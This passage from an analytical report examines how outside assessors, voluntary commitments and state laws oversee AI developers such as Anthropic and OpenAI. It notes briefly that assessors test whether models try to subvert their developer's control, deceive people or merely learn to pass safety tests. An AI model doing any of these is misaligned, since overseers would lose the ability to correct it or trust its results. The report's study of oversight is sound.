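On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

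In a reply with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but saw no reason to withhold it from a committee that could read it in private. This seems right, unless Anthropic thinks that Parliament would leak the material, because the company had already decided that it could safely show such information to six people from a nonprofit.

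### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answered no, a month before Anthropic published its terms. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. By Gyges's account, METR has about 35 staff, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Gyges points out that those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

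METR's behaviour answers part of this criticism. It publicly disputed Anthropic's reading of its own warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it depends less on developers than its free use of their models might suggest. But Gyges doubts that all of METR's funding is independent, because $10 million came through a programme whose backers include investors in Anthropic.

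The criticism that there are too few assessors is harder to answer. Six people can examine a few subjects thoroughly, but they can't watch everything a company of that size does. They also have to keep a working relationship with the people they assess. Friendship is more likely to affect which questions they postpone than to make them invent favourable answers, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this influence.

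### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each assessor's access depends on what it is studying.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. They will look at training, safety tests and internal use, and at whether OpenAI would notice a model planning such an attempt. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limitations publicly as an essential part of the deal. Apollo needs that right because it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

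Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has agreed to spend six weeks working on OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of the requests and OpenAI's answers. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction, since harm during internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding assessors.

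Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other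 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own agreement, also writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Has an assessor changed a release?

The agreements with OpenAI are too recent to have a track record. Transluce was due to start in early December 2026, and Apollo's four-month engagement had barely begun. METR has been at Anthropic for longer, but no public document shows that its embedded work has delayed, restricted or cancelled a release.

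Developers came closest to making a real sacrifice in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which are racing each other, had both reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. But both did so after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI did so before it had any embedded assessors. METR's staff were already at Anthropic and may have argued for slowing down there, but the incidents alone would explain both companies' decisions.

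Ordinary outside testing has a longer history. OpenAI has used it since GPT-4 and says it has shaped deployment decisions. For GPT-5, outside teams examined whether the model could act on its own for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and help with hacking. A result in one of these tests could plausibly have led OpenAI to add a safeguard, but to confirm this, outsiders would need the release plans from before and after the test.

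In October 2025, METR published its recommendations for OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download, along with what OpenAI did in response. Readers can therefore compare the advice with OpenAI's actions, but the advice concerned how to test the models, not whether to release them.

### Auditors and state laws

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI with the White House. In early December they agreed to deadlines for carrying it out, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of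 independent directors to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm on 30 December, then launch three models before the firm reported anything, though the companies may well do better than that.

State laws are harder for developers to avoid. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to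 require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's law has already affected what companies disclose. OpenAI (2026) published a new governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's rules. None of the three state laws is publicly known to have delayed or changed a release, and two had not taken effect by early December.

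| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Power over a release | Can the company end it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Oversees major releases from inside the company | None known | Reported power to delay | Probably not, because of its agreements with two states |
| Anthropic's trust | Not public in detail | None known | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Unclear; its terms can change |
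| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Yes, with redactions | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's assessors | Limited to agreed subjects | Yes, with redactions and some bans | None | Probably, and the pilots are short anyway |
| White House auditors | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | None announced | Yes |
| State laws | Incident reports, and audits in Illinois from 2028 | Developers must publish their safety frameworks | No general power to approve releases | No |

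The assessors who publish the most have no power over a release, which is controlled mainly by bodies that publish the least. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI partly connects an assessor to such a body. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything about internal models that Transluce can't publish, and Transluce can take complaints about access directly to the committee. If Transluce found a dangerous fault, it could therefore tell people who are reportedly able to stop a launch. A dated committee decision that followed such a warning and went against the wishes of OpenAI's managers would be very good evidence that outside scrutiny had changed a release.

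### Voluntary access or legal duty

The companies' best argument for voluntary arrangements is speed. METR was working inside Anthropic in August 2026, while the audits that Illinois requires will start in 2028. Voluntary terms are also easier to revise. OpenAI and Transluce already intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, whereas a legislature that chose the wrong test might take years to correct it. Anthropic also says that some evidence about its models would help criminals or competitors if it became public, so a few trusted outsiders should examine it instead.

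Cotra gives another reason for caution about mandatory audits. Accountants can check a company's books because there are settled rules for keeping them, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model that scores well on a safety test may only have learned to pass it. An auditor would therefore be certifying somebody's judgement. Cotra wants developers to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can work out proper standards, which they can't easily do when a company redacts most of the important parts.

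Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to fill this gap themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The companies know the technology better than most regulators, but they would be writing the tests they have to pass.

Critics who prefer legal duties mainly worry that companies will end voluntary scrutiny when it starts to cost them money. As Gyges puts it, "you cannot simply opt out of legally required oversight". Anthropic could end METR's access after a damaging report, much as Google closed its council. The prospect of bad publicity gives METR some protection, but a company might accept a week of bad headlines to save a product worth billions. These critics would add that Axon's former advisers reached a similar conclusion about needing law as a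 backstop.

Anthropic doesn't oppose legislation. In refusing Byrne's request, White pointed out that Amodei had just proposed five principles for AI safety laws, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. The disagreement is partly about whether voluntary assessments help bring about such laws or make them seem less urgent, and there is not yet much evidence either way.

California may combine the two approaches. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom named four experts to advise on proposals that would require developers to accept embedded outside assessors and build an emergency shut-off for their most advanced models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). Such a law would stop a developer from dismissing its assessors after a bad report. The assessors would check safety frameworks and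 test results, but the proposals, as announced, do not include a power to hold back a release. An annual audit would leave a similar gap, since a developer that releases a model every three months could launch four between audits.
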